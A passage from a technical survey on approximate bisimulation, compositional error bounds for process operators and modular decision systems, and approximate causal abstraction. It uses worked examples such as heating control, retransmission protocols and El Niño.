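A tolerance on probabilities alone is of little use when outputs are continuous, because even a constant error of 0.1 degrees in a predicted temperature gives the maximum total variation. Control engineers therefore also measure the distance between trajectories. Antoine Girard and George Pappas used this approach in 2007 to develop approximate bisimulation for systems without randomness.

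Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016), in *Verification of General Markov Decision Processes by Approximate Similarity Relations*, combine the two kinds of tolerance. In their notation ε is the tolerance on outputs, and δ is the tolerance on probability that this section has so far called ε. The detailed model simulates the simple one if some relation between their states meets these conditions:

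- Related states have outputs at most ε apart.
- For every control input to the simple model, there is an input to the detailed model that lets a coupling keep the next states related with probability at least 1 − δ.
- A coupling of the starting states makes them related with probability at least 1 − δ.

The detailed model has to be able to follow the simple one, but not the reverse, because the requirement is meant for control. An engineer designs a control strategy on the simple model, and a rule called an interface translates each input into one for the detailed model.

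The outputs of the two models stay within ε of each other throughout N steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴺ⁺¹, where the extra factor comes from the starting states. If an engineer wants to keep a room between 20 and 21 degrees and ε is 0.1, they can design a strategy to keep the simple model between 20.1 and 20.9 degrees. The detailed model's probability of staying in the wider range is then lower than the simple model's probability of staying in the narrower one by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ⁺¹.

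The two tolerances behave differently over time. The guarantee on probability gets weaker with every step, but the output error can remain bounded forever. Haesaert and colleagues show this with two models whose random disturbances differ by at most c at each step. The rest of the dynamics shrink any gap between the states by a factor L < 1. If the gap is at most c/(1 − L) now, then at the next step it is at most

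L × c/(1 − L) + c = c/(1 − L)

so it never exceeds this value. With c = 0.1 and L = 0.9, the states stay within 1 unit of each other for all time, and δ is 0. If the dynamics did not shrink the gap, the limit would grow by 0.1 at every step.

Both tolerances add across levels. If the second model simulates the first with tolerances (ε₁, δ₁), and a third simulates the second with (ε₂, δ₂), then the third simulates the first with (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). Haesaert and colleagues use this to simplify a system with normally distributed noise. They first cut off the rare large disturbances, which increases only the probability tolerance δ, and then remove the noise altogether, which increases only the output tolerance ε.

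A higher cutoff increases ε and reduces δ. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees and L is 0.5, a cutoff at two standard deviations gives ε = 0.4 degrees and δ = 0.046, and a cutoff at three gives ε = 0.6 degrees and δ = 0.0027. Over the starting state and 11 steps, the probability that the output error exceeds ε at some point is at most 0.43 with the first cutoff and 0.032 with the second.

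Haesaert and colleagues tested the method on a model of an office building with two heated zones. Their simple model leaves out the noise and the outdoor temperature. They set tolerances of 0.16 degrees for the output error and 0.073 for the probability of exceeding it at each step, then designed a controller to bring both zones to between 20.5 and 21 degrees and keep them there. In a simulated run of 200 steps, the error exceeded 0.16 degrees four times. Because the controller resets the simple model whenever the two models separate, the theory allows up to about 15 such errors on average (0.073 × 200).

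With δ at 0.073, the bound on the probability that the models separate at least once passes one half within ten steps and is practically 1 after 200. The expected number of separations is more useful for a controller that can recover from them.

### Perturbing the probabilities

The tolerances so far compare two models whose probabilities are known. An engineer with estimated probabilities might instead ask whether the true systems could be exactly bisimilar. Spork and colleagues define ε-perturbed bisimulation for this purpose, building on work by Stefan Kiefer and Qiyi Tang. Two chains are ε-perturbed bisimilar if adjusting their transition probabilities can make them bisimilar, with the absolute changes at each state adding up to at most ε.

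A and B are 0.01-perturbed bisimilar. Raising A's failure probability from 0 to 0.005 and lowering B's from 0.01 to 0.005 makes the two components identical. Each adjustment changes two of that component's probabilities by 0.005 each.

Spork and colleagues rank this and several related notions. Each relation in the table implies the ones below it, but the converse does not hold. A transitive ε-bisimulation is an ε-bisimulation that also sorts states into classes.

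| Relation | Sorts states into classes | Tolerances add across levels | Bounds behavior over k steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-perturbed bisimulation | yes | no | yes |
| Transitive ε-bisimulation | yes | no | yes |
| ε-bisimulation | no | yes | yes |
| Closed-set version | no | yes | no |

The gap between the first and third rows can be large. For any positive ε up to ¼, there are two chains that are ε-bisimilar but not ¼-perturbed bisimilar. So even when two models differ only slightly at each step, a small correction may not make them agree.

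A tool needs classes to merge states, but using classes means that two exactly bisimilar chains can get different answers when compared with the same third chain. Spork and colleagues give an example with four states in a row, where the middle two are exactly bisimilar and the outer two are too far apart to share a class. Matching this chain to a second one requires putting one middle state in a class with the first state and the other in a class with the last. If the middle states have already been merged, the merged state would have to join both classes, so the match fails.

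This also explains why tolerances for ε-perturbed bisimilarity cannot be added, since exact bisimilarity is the case of tolerance 0. Chains that are ε-perturbed bisimilar are also ε-bisimilar, however, and tolerances for this weaker relation can be added, so an engineer who applies several such approximations in sequence can still get a valid total.

The stronger relations are also harder to compute. Deciding whether two chains are ε-bisimilar takes polynomial time, although the known method needs on the order of n⁷ operations for n states. Spork and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for the first two relations in the table. But checking a proposed sorting of states into classes is easy, so a tool can still use these relations if it starts from a good guess.

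### When the distance jumps

A bisimilarity distance calculated from estimated probabilities may not be close to the true distance, as Manfred Jaeger and colleagues pointed out in 2014. Fatmi and colleagues give an example with three states s, t and u, in which both t and u are at distance 0.05 from s. A small error in the probabilities raises the distance from s to t in proportion to the error, but the distance from s to u jumps to 1, however small the error is.

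This makes the shortcut of evaluating a formula in only one of two nearby states unreliable. If an error of 0.1 is acceptable, the shortcut is still safe for s and t as long as the perturbation is below 0.05. It fails for s and u under any perturbation, because their probabilities of eventually reaching a certain label then differ by more than 0.1.

In 2025 Fatmi and colleagues proved that a very small perturbation can sharply raise the distance but cannot sharply lower it. The danger is therefore that a calculated distance is far too small.

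A and B show where the jump comes from. Their distance is 0 if B's failure probability is exactly 0, but 1 if it is any larger. When the probability is 0, the two linked copies keep moving side by side without ever reaching the same state. If B instead has even a tiny probability of failing at each step, there are therefore unlimited opportunities for a failure to separate them.

Fatmi and colleagues contrast a similar pair with two coins, each tossed until it lands tails. One coin is fair and the other lands tails with probability ½ + ε. The distance between them is ε/(½ + ε), which is 0.0196 for ε = 0.01 and shrinks to 0 with ε. With the best coupling, both coins land tails together with probability ½ on every toss, and from then on the two copies are in the same state, so the difference between the coins can matter for only about two tosses on average.

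This suggests defining two states as robustly bisimilar if some choice of couplings makes copies started in them reach the same state, not merely bisimilar states, with probability 1. In 2025, Fatmi and colleagues proved that the distance between robustly bisimilar states stays close to 0 under all small enough perturbations. In 2026, they proved the converse, that the distance between any other two bisimilar states can jump.

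The proof of the converse moves a tiny amount of probability, different for each state, from every state to one with a different label. This gives every pair of bisimilar states a small chance of separating at each step. Copies that can go on indefinitely without meeting then separate with a probability that does not go to 0 as the perturbation shrinks.

They also extended the result to states that are not bisimilar. Copies started in s and t show different labels at some point with probability at least d(s, t), so they end up in the same state with probability at most 1 − d(s, t). The distance is continuous exactly when some choice of couplings reaches this maximum. Under that choice, with probability 1, the copies either show different labels at some point or end up in the same state.

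### Estimated coins

The distance also jumps, less obviously, when a coin is tossed forever. Fatmi and colleagues consider a score that goes up by one for each tails and down by one for each heads. With a fair coin the score swings without limit in both directions, but with a coin that favors tails even slightly it eventually climbs to infinity. The complete record of tosses is therefore enough to tell which coin was tossed, and the distance between the two coins is 1 however small the bias.

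The same holds for a coin that favors heads, so a model that estimates the probability of heads as 0.501 and one that estimates it as 0.9 are both at distance 1 from a fair coin. Here, the undiscounted distance is no better than exact bisimulation at telling a good estimate from a bad one.

A one-step tolerance does separate the two estimates. The first is 0.001-bisimilar to the fair coin, and the second is only 0.4-bisimilar. For the first, the probability of any event over the next 100 tosses is off by at most 0.095. The tolerance also varies continuously with the transition probabilities. If each state's transition probabilities change by at most η in total variation, both sides of the defining inequality change by at most η, so states that were ε-bisimilar are still (ε + 2η)-bisimilar.

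### Checking for jumps in practice

Fatmi and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds every pair of states whose distance may jump. It starts with the pairs that are bisimilar but not robustly so. It then adds each pair for which every optimal coupling gives positive probability to a pair already on the list, and repeats this step until no pairs are left to add.

They implemented the test in PRISM, a widely used verification tool, and ran it on a laptop. The results for three of the models are:

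| Model | States | Time for distances (s) | Time for jump test (s) | Pairs that cannot jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retransmission protocol | 143 | 156 | 253 | 22.9% |
| Anonymity protocol | 77 | 127 | 8.5 | 16.7% |
| Oscillators | 57 | 5.1 | 0.002 | 94.6% |

The test took longer than computing the distances on only one benchmark, the retransmission protocol with one particular property. Computing the distances limited the experiments to small models.

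Robust bisimilarity can be computed without the distances, so it works on larger models. In the 2025 experiments, ordinary bisimilarity reduced a version of the anonymity protocol from 111,294 states to 81 in 0.19 seconds, while robust bisimilarity left 38,770 states and took 49 minutes. For that model, most of the reduction depended on the probabilities being exactly right. For most of the other benchmarks, both methods gave the same reduced model.

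The test assumes that a perturbation can change any probability, including making an impossible move possible, as happens when B's failure probability rises from 0. An engineer who knows that a component cannot fail need not worry about this jump, and Fatmi and colleagues plan to study perturbations that keep impossible moves impossible. They also leave open how to bound the size of a jump.

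## Replacing one part of a larger system, 2014 to 2026

The bounds so far compare two complete systems. An engineer who replaces one part of a system with an approximation needs to know how much the whole system's behavior can change. Desharnais and colleagues asked this about the telephone exchange. The answer depends mostly on how often the system uses the part.

Gebler and colleagues study the question in process calculi, small formal languages for describing systems that run step by step. A process performs actions, such as sending a message, and an operator builds a new process from others, for example by running one after another. The bisimilarity distance works as before, with actions in place of labels. Two processes are at distance 1 if one can immediately perform an action that the other cannot. If a process has several possible moves, the other must match each of them, and the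 worst match determines the distance.

Suppose a simple process takes one step and then finishes, while an imperfect version gets stuck after that step with probability 0.01. Without discounting, the distance between the two is 0.01.

### Operators that at most add errors

An operator f is nonexpansive if replacing its parts changes the whole by no more than the sum of the distances between the old parts and the new ones:

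d(f(s₁, …, sₙ), f(t₁, …, tₙ)) ≤ d(s₁, t₁) + … + d(sₙ, tₙ)

For an operator with one part, this is the same as a nonexpansive map. Gebler and colleagues prove that sequencing, choice and parallel composition are all nonexpansive and give a more precise bound for each. The table shows the bounds without discounting, where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from each part to its replacement.

| Operator | Bound | Value for d₁ = 0.1 and d₂ = 0.2 |
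|---|---|---|
| Take a step, then continue as part 1 with probability p or as part 2 otherwise | p d₁ + (1 − p) d₂ | 0.15 for p = ½ |
| Free choice between the parts | max(d₁, d₂) | 0.20 |
| Part 1, then part 2 | d₁ + (1 − d₁) d₂ | 0.28 |
| Both parts in parallel | d₁ + (1 − d₁) d₂ | 0.28 |

The bound for parallel parts follows from linking each part to its replacement, independently of the other pair. Part 1 and its replacement keep agreeing with probability 0.9, and part 2 and its replacement with probability 0.8. Both pairs keep agreeing with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the two systems differ with probability at most 0.28. The same formula holds for parts in sequence, because a difference in part 2 matters only if part 1 and its replacement still agreed when they finished.

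For another random-choice operator, the bound is the maximum of the two parts' errors instead of their weighted average. This is because the operator chooses at random only when both parts can perform the next action. If only one can, that part moves with certainty and contributes its full error.

For any values of d₁ and d₂, these bounds are exact for some parts, so improving them requires knowing more about the parts than their distances. In a particular system, however, the bounds can be far too high. Suppose two versions of a part differ only in what they do after an action a, and the rest of the system must act in step with the part but can only perform b. The part then never reaches the point where the versions differ, so the distance between the two systems is 0. Gebler and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between parts relative to a given surrounding system, which would ignore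 such differences, but they leave the details to future work.

### Using a part more than once

Running the job twice gives the imperfect version two chances to get stuck. The distance between the two-job runs is 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199, which is more than the 0.01 between the single jobs. Running a part twice is therefore not a nonexpansive operator, because a nonexpansive operator never increases the distance between the parts it is applied to.

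For n repetitions, the bound is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

which is never more than nd. The same bound holds for n copies running in parallel. Operators like these, which magnify the total error by at most a fixed factor K, are Lipschitz continuous. Here K is n.

Gebler and colleagues argue that an even weaker property, uniform continuity, is enough for reasoning about a system through its parts. An operator is uniformly continuous if it has a modulus, a function z that turns distances between parts into a bound on the distance between wholes:

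d(f(s₁, …, sₙ), f(t₁, …, tₙ)) ≤ z(d(s₁, t₁), …, d(sₙ, tₙ))

The modulus must be 0 when all the distances are 0 and must approach 0 as they do. An engineer can then choose any positive tolerance for the whole system and find a tolerance for the parts that guarantees it. If the job is repeated 50 times, a tolerance of 0.05 for the whole run requires the probability of getting stuck in each repetition to be at most about 0.001.

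### Operators with no modulus

When repeated forever, the perfect job behaves like component A and the imperfect job behaves like component B. Endless repetition therefore turns any positive distance between the two jobs, even 0.01, into a distance of 1, so no modulus exists.

The same problem affects operators that start an unlimited number of parallel copies of a part, or that may repeat a part any number of times before moving on to another. A random limit on the number of copies can solve it. If an operator stops making new copies with probability p each time, it makes 1/p copies on average, and Gebler and colleagues show that it is Lipschitz continuous with K = 1/p. With p = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the part becomes at most 0.092 in the whole.

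Randomness does not always help. The random version of "repeat, then move on" tosses a coin only when both parts can perform the next action. If the repeated part can always perform an action that the other part cannot, the coin may never be tossed, and the repetition can continue forever.

Discounting makes all of these operators Lipschitz continuous. With discount factor c, endless repetition has Lipschitz constant K = 1/(1 − c), which is 10 at c = 0.9 and 100 at c = 0.99. At c = 0.9 the two jobs are 0.009 apart, and the bound for repeating them forever is 0.083, which exactly equals the discounted distance between A and B. However, a small discounted distance does not rule out large differences at late steps.

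When a mission's length is known, an engineer can again avoid both problems by counting only the first k steps, without discounting. At most k repetitions can start in those steps, so the bound is 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ.

### Copies that make more copies

Some operators multiply errors much faster. Gebler and colleagues discuss one modelled on an operating system's fork operation, which splits a running process in two. Each resulting process can split again, so k rounds of splitting produce 2ᵏ copies.

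Suppose a part has k opportunities to split and then performs a task that fails with probability 0.01. On its own, the part follows a single branch, so without discounting it is 0.01 away from a version that never fails. Under the fork operator, k = 5 produces 32 copies, and the distance rises to 0.275. With k = 10 there are 1,024 copies, and at least one of them is almost certain to fail. Without discounting, the operator has no modulus, because increasing k brings the distance arbitrarily close to 1, however small the task's chance of failure.

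With discounting, the operator is uniformly continuous but still not Lipschitz continuous. Its distance obeys the following bound for every k:

2ᵏ d + cᵏ

The first term covers differences in the first k steps, when there can be at most 2ᵏ copies. The second is the most that all later steps can contribute. At c = 0.9, the best choice of k gives a bound of 0.60 for parts 0.001 apart and 0.24 for parts one millionth apart. Making the part a thousand times more accurate tightens the bound only by a factor of 2.5, so uniform continuity alone does not ensure a useful bound.

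### Counting copies from an operator's rules

*Fixed-point Characterization of Compositionality Properties of Probabilistic Processes Combinators* (Gebler and Tini, 2014) gives a general method for deriving an operator's bound from only the rules that define it, which avoids the work of proving a separate bound for every operator. One such rule might be that if x can perform a and become x′, then f(x) can perform a and become two copies of x′ running in parallel.

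The method counts how many copies of each part an operator can create. All counts start at 0, and each pass through the rules updates them. A pass adds the counts of processes that run in parallel and weights the counts of random outcomes by their probabilities. Where there is a free choice, it uses a count large enough to cover every option. The counts converge to a least fixed point, as the bisimilarity distance does. If the final counts m₁, …, mₙ are all finite, the operator is uniformly continuous, with the modulus

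z(d₁, …, dₙ) = min(1, m₁d₁ + … + mₙdₙ)

The example rule creates two copies, so parts that are 0.1 apart give a bound of 0.2. Gebler and Tini also give a sharper formula for a fixed number of copies, which yields 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, the exact distance in their example. If an operator creates two copies with probability ½ and otherwise stops, the average number of copies is 1, so the modulus gives a bound of 0.1, while the sharper formula gives half of 0.19, or 0.095.

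An operator can reveal a difference between two versions of a part without running the part any further. In one example, the operator lets a part take one step, checks whether it could take another, and then stops. If one version can always take the second step and the other can do so only 90 percent of the time, the check alone makes the distance between the two systems 0.1. The method therefore counts a check as a use of the part.

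The distance also counts two copies of a part when the system will run only one. Suppose two versions of a part differ with probability 0.9 after their first step. If an operator then offers a choice between two independent copies, the difference has two chances to appear, and the distance rises to 1 − 0.1², or 0.99.

For endless replication the count is infinite, so the formula gives 1 for any positive error. This agrees with the finding that this operator has no modulus.

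The method does not allow rules that depend on the numerical value of a part's probabilities, because such rules can break continuity even if they copy nothing. For example, if a system acts only when a part's probability of success is at least ½, lowering that probability from ½ to 0.499 stops the system from acting.

### A protocol that resends lost messages

Gebler and colleagues apply their bounds to a protocol in which a remote control sends a series of N data items to a television. Each item is lost with probability p. The television acknowledges every item it receives, and the acknowledgment is lost with probability q. If no acknowledgment arrives, the remote control resends the item, up to a fixed number of attempts.

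The comparison is with an ideal protocol whose channels never lose anything. For a single item, the distance between the real and ideal channels is at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). The television is the same in both systems, so running it in parallel adds no error. Sending N items repeats the channel N times, which gives a bound for the whole protocol of

1 − ((1 − p)(1 − q))ᴺ

With N = 20 and both loss probabilities at 0.01, the bound is 0.33. By the same calculation, the whole protocol stays within 0.01 of the ideal one if each channel is within about 0.0005 of a perfect channel.

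The bound of 0.33 is the probability that the remote control has to resend at least one item. A viewer may not care about that. If the remote control can send each item twice, the probability that both attempts fail for some item is only about 0.8 percent. The distance also bounds this probability, but very loosely, because it counts every retry as a difference in behavior.

### Modules in a feedback loop

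*A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2026) addresses the same question for decision systems built from modules, such as a perception module that feeds a controller. The quantity of interest is the expected total reward under a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions), with future rewards discounted by γ.

Zhang first bounds the error from replacing a whole decision process with a simpler one. An abstraction map sends each detailed state to a simple one, and both models have the same actions. Let ε be the largest difference in immediate reward over all states and actions. Let τ be the largest total variation between the next-state distributions, after mapping the detailed states to simple ones. If rewards lie between −R and R, no value can exceed V = R/(1 − γ) in size. A policy designed for the simple model then has values in the two models that differ by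 at most

(ε + 2γVτ) / (1 − γ)

Zhang's formula has no factor of 2 because it uses a total variation twice as large as the one defined earlier. At each step, the models can differ by ε in immediate reward. Moving probability τ from the best possible future to the worst changes the expected future value by at most 2Vτ, which the discount reduces to 2γVτ. Summing the discounted errors over all steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

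This can be applied to components A and B by giving A a "failed" state that it never enters from "working" and giving each component a reward of 1 per working step. Then ε is 0 and τ is 0.01. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 1.8, while the true difference in value is 0.83. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 198, although no two values can differ by more than 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound based on the bisimilarity distance was exact in both cases, because that distance depends on how much the possible next states differ. Zhang's bound is easier to compute because it requires comparing only single steps, but it treats every wrong move as losing the most value possible.

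A second result covers modules inside larger systems. Zhang treats each module as a function that maps the value of whatever comes next to the value of the module's starting state. The error of a replacement module is the largest difference between its function and the original's, over all future values within a fixed limit.

Suppose two modules take turns in a loop, and their replacements have errors e₁ and e₂. In one round, the replacements change the value by at most e₁ + γe₂, because the second module's error passes through the first and is discounted once. Any difference D in the value after the round is discounted twice, so

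D ≤ e₁ + γe₂ + γ²D, and therefore D ≤ (e₁ + γe₂) / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9 and both errors at 0.1, the bound is 1.

In larger systems, replacing one module changes the value by at most Le / (1 − κ), where e is the module's error and L is the most that the rest of the system can magnify that error in a single pass. The factor κ, which must be below 1, is the largest fraction of a difference in future value that can remain after one trip around the whole loop. Any smaller loops inside the system increase L. If the replacement is a simplified model with its own states, e is at most ε + 2γVτ, the numerator of the earlier bound. In that case, Zhang also requires adapters that connect the detailed and simple modules to the rest of the system in the same way.

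Zhang assumes that rewards are bounded, γ is below 1 and the rest of the system stays the same. Every feedback loop must also be contractive, meaning it shrinks differences by at least a fixed factor on each round. The module may appear only once in the system's wiring, so the theorem does not cover a system that copies it. A loop can still run a single module forever, because discounting makes each later round count for less, just as it does for endless repetition in a process calculus.

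Like a discounted distance, the guarantee says little about late failures.

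## Causal abstraction relaxed from exact to approximate, 2017 to 2019

Unlike bisimulation, causal abstraction must also preserve the effects of interventions, and a simplified model that predicts observations well can fail to do so. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with cholesterol. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some diet experiments found that raising it increased the disease and others found the opposite. The total combines LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk, and HDL cholesterol, which lowers it. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL changes the total as much as one that adds 20 units of HDL, but the two diets have opposite effects on the risk, so a model in which total cholesterol is the only cause cannot predict both.

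### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition that rules out such models. Alongside the abstraction map τ between states, they use a second map ω that turns each intervention on the detailed model into one on the simpler model. The simpler model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(distribution of the detailed model under i) = distribution of the simpler model under ω(i)

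Every intervention on the simpler model must correspond to at least one intervention on the detailed model. The map ω must also preserve order, so that adding to an intervention in the detailed model never means undoing one in the simpler model. Suppose the simpler model keeps only the sum of two quantities, A and B, and A is 1 without intervention. Setting B to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting A to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The map cannot translate these steps into "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0", because the second intervention would contradict the first, even though the two steps are compatible in the detailed model.

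Averaging sometimes gives an exact transformation. Suppose two heaters each run at between 0 and 2 kilowatts, and each warms a room by 3 degrees per kilowatt. The room warms by 6 degrees per kilowatt of average power, however that power is split between the heaters. If one heater instead adds 2 degrees per kilowatt and the other adds 4, an average of 1 kilowatt can warm the room by anything from 4 to 8 degrees, so the average alone can't predict the temperature.

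The general result covers n causes with linear effects on m variables. If each cause's effects on the m variables add up to the same number a, the average effect is an/m times the average cause, plus noise. (Rubenstein and colleagues print the factor as a/m; Beckers and Halpern give the correct one.)

Exact transformations compose across levels, since applying one after another gives a third.

### A stricter definition

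Beckers and Halpern showed that exact transformations can connect unrelated models. Any two models can be set up to allow no interventions and to make one context certain in each, so that each model has a single possible outcome. A map that sends every state of the first model to the outcome of the second then makes the second an exact transformation of the first, and a similar map in the other direction makes the first an exact transformation of the second.

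Choosing ω separately from τ causes another problem. Suppose lamp 2 copies lamp 1 in one model, while the two lamps are independent in another. The only allowed intervention in the first model is to switch lamp 1, and the only one in the second is to switch both lamps to the same setting. The results are identical, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though only the first has a causal link between the lamps.

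Their stricter definition, called τ-abstraction, removes this freedom. The map τ must reach every state of the simpler model, and it determines ω. An intervention on the detailed model corresponds to one on the simpler model only if τ maps the states allowed by the first exactly onto the states allowed by the second. For example, setting both heaters corresponds to setting their average, but setting only the first heater to 2 kilowatts has no counterpart, because the average could still be anything from 1 to 2 kilowatts.

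The two models must also agree in every single context, whatever the probabilities of the contexts. Let M_L(u, i) be the state that the detailed, low-level model reaches in context u under intervention i, and let M_H be the simpler, high-level model. A third map, τ_U, matches the contexts of the two models. The requirement is then

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every context and every allowed intervention. One can intervene first and then abstract, or abstract first and then intervene, and reach the same state.

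Whether a simpler model is an exact abstraction of a detailed one can depend on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object by its velocity, height and mass in the detailed model, and by its kinetic and potential energy in the simpler one. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so it corresponds to no intervention in the simpler model. But it changes the energies, so the abstraction fails. The abstraction becomes exact if the only allowed interventions set velocity, height and mass together. An exact abstraction therefore guarantees nothing about interventions outside the allowed set.

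In a strong abstraction, the simpler model must allow every intervention that sets its variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that the results of all such interventions are enough to identify an entire causal model. Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful case in practice. A constructive abstraction sorts the detailed variables into clusters, possibly leaving some out, and computes each variable of the simpler model from one cluster. They conjectured that, apart from minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive.

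### El Niño as an approximate abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that the distributions might only need to be approximately equal, because a slightly inaccurate model with few variables can be more useful than an accurate but complex one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) showed how to measure the error. Its main example is El Niño, the recurring warming of the eastern Pacific.

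The example comes from Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data*. They used 13,140 wind maps and 13,140 sea temperature maps of the equatorial Pacific, each with 495 grid points. Their algorithm grouped wind maps that predicted similar sea temperatures, and grouped temperature maps by how often they occurred with each group of wind maps. They set the number of groups to four for each kind of map.

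One of the temperature groups largely coincided with El Niño, although the algorithm had no information about when El Niños had occurred. About 75 percent of the maps in that group passed the conventional El Niño threshold of 0.5 degrees above normal in one region of the Pacific. El Niño arose only when winds along the equator were unusually westerly, and then only about a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters of those cases, the water off the American coast was warm but there was no El Niño.

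Chalupka and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions, because nobody had manipulated the winds and sea temperature also affects wind. Beckers and colleagues set this warning aside and treat wind as a cause of temperature. In their simpler model, C stands for the wind group and E for the temperature group. Setting C to "westerly" can mean imposing any of many wind maps. The abstraction is exact only if, in a given context, all of those maps lead to the value of E that the simpler model predicts.

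### The worst-case distance

Beckers and colleagues start with a distance d_H between states of the simpler model. The error of the abstraction is

min over τ_U, max over i and u, of d_H( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

Each way of matching contexts has a worst-case error, which is the largest distance between the results of the two routes across all allowed interventions and contexts. The abstraction error is the smallest of these worst-case errors. If it is at most α, the simpler model is an α-approximate abstraction, and if it is 0, the abstraction is exact.

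They minimize over matchings because they consider the choice of matching unimportant. For two models with the same variables and contexts, they define a separate distance that compares the models in the same context, without minimizing. A model within α of another by this distance is an α-approximation of it.

An older measure, the structural intervention distance, counts the pairs of variables for which intervening on the first affects the second differently in the two models. It covers only interventions on single variables, and it counts a difference of 0.001 as much as a difference of 1. The 2019 measure covers interventions on any allowed combination of variables and accounts for the size of each difference.

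Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose the distance d_H. For example, a researcher who wants to predict people's height but not their gender can give gender a weight of zero. Later work objected to having to choose a distance at all.

Suppose both climate models have the same four contexts. Under westerly winds, the simpler model predicts El Niño in the first context and warm water in the other three. Most westerly wind maps produce the same outcomes in the detailed model, but one unusual map also produces El Niño in the second context. Let d_H be 0 for equal temperature states and 1 for different ones. The error is then 1, because the models disagree in the second context under that map. Matching the contexts differently doesn't reduce the error, since the unusual map produces El Niño in two contexts and the simpler model predicts it in only one.

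### Three probabilistic versions

When contexts have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues average over the contexts instead of taking the worst one. The error is then the expected distance under the worst intervention, with the best matching of contexts. If the four contexts in the example are equally likely, the error falls from 1 to 0.25.

A second version measures the probability that the distance is at least some threshold β, again under the worst intervention. It suits people who can tolerate small errors but not large ones. A model that is always 0.1 degrees off has the same expected error as one that is 10 degrees off in one context out of a hundred. With β set to 1 degree, the first has an error of 0 and the second 0.01.

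Both versions still use the worst detailed intervention, which can be too strict because that intervention may be very unlikely. A room set to 70°F could have the right average with one corner scorching and the rest freezing, but a heater with a fan would rarely produce that. The third version therefore uses an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each detailed way of carrying out a simple intervention. The error is the expected distance over contexts and detailed interventions, for the worst intervention on the simpler model. If the unusual wind map has a probability of 0.1 when somebody forces C to "westerly", the error is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025.

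| Measure | Contexts | Wind maps | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | worst | worst | 1 |
| Expected error | average | worst | 0.25 |
| Expected error with an intervention distribution | average | average | 0.025 |

*Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) studies variables that record only whether an event occurred, such as a quantity exceeding a very high threshold. Forcing the event requires an intervention distribution over the quantity's detailed values, and the paper uses the distribution that the quantity naturally has when the event occurs. This is a reasonable default, but an actual intervention may produce quite different values.

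### What a small error guarantees

If the worst-case error is at most α, the two models differ by at most α in every context and under every allowed intervention. Any score that changes no faster than the distance d_H therefore also differs by at most α between the models, even if the probabilities of the contexts change.

The expected version bounds averages. Matching the contexts also pairs the two models' outcomes, which couples their outcome distributions under each intervention. The Kantorovich distance between those distributions is therefore at most α, and so is the difference in the expected value of any such score. If d_H is 1 for any two different states, the probability of every event also differs by at most α. In the climate example the bound is exact, since the unusual map leads to El Niño with probability ½ and the simpler model predicts ¼.

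An expected error of α also means that the distance is β or more with probability at most α/β. For example, if the expected error is 0.1 degrees, an error of at least 1 degree has probability at most 10 percent. The threshold version gives this kind of guarantee directly, but it doesn't limit how large the rare errors are.

A guarantee that averages over contexts holds only for one set of probabilities. If the climate changed so that the second context had a probability of 0.9, the simpler model would be wrong 90 percent of the time under the unusual wind map. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2025) instead takes the worst case over all context distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the estimated one. This is a compromise between relying on one distribution and requiring agreement under all of them.

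Averaging the error over an intervention distribution weakens the guarantee further. The error of 0.025 applies when the method of changing the wind produces the unusual map one time in ten. If the method always produces that map, the error is 0.25, which can't be inferred from the average alone.

Beckers and colleagues still take the worst case over interventions on the simpler model, but many later measures average over these interventions too, which can hide a large error that occurs under a rare intervention. Felekis and colleagues average to make the computation practical. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also averages over interventions, as does interchange intervention accuracy, a common score for explanations of neural networks.

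### Two problems with matching contexts

The expected error can be large even if the two models make the same predictions for every experiment. Suppose that in one model half of all patients recover whether or not they take a drug, and the other half never recover. In a second model, half recover only with the drug and the other half only without it. Both models predict a 50 percent recovery rate with or without the drug.

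Computing the error requires matching the two kinds of patient in the first model with the two kinds in the second. Under one matching, the models agree for every patient who takes the drug and disagree for every patient who doesn't, and the other matching does the reverse. The expected error is therefore 1, the maximum. An error of 0 implies that the two models give the same distribution under every intervention. Beckers and colleagues state that the converse also holds, but this example shows that it doesn't.

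The measure is stricter because it also compares counterfactuals, such as what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* makes this distinction explicit. Its measure compares the models context by context, but it also describes a variant that averages over the contexts first, which checks only the effects of interventions.

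The expected version also requires the matching to map the probabilities of the detailed contexts exactly onto those of the simple ones. If the detailed model has two contexts with probability ½ each, and the simpler model has two with estimated probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, no such matching exists. The definition then assigns no error value, even though the simpler model is nearly perfect. Replacing the matching with a coupling, which can split the probability of one context between two others, would solve this problem.

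### Combining an abstraction with an approximation

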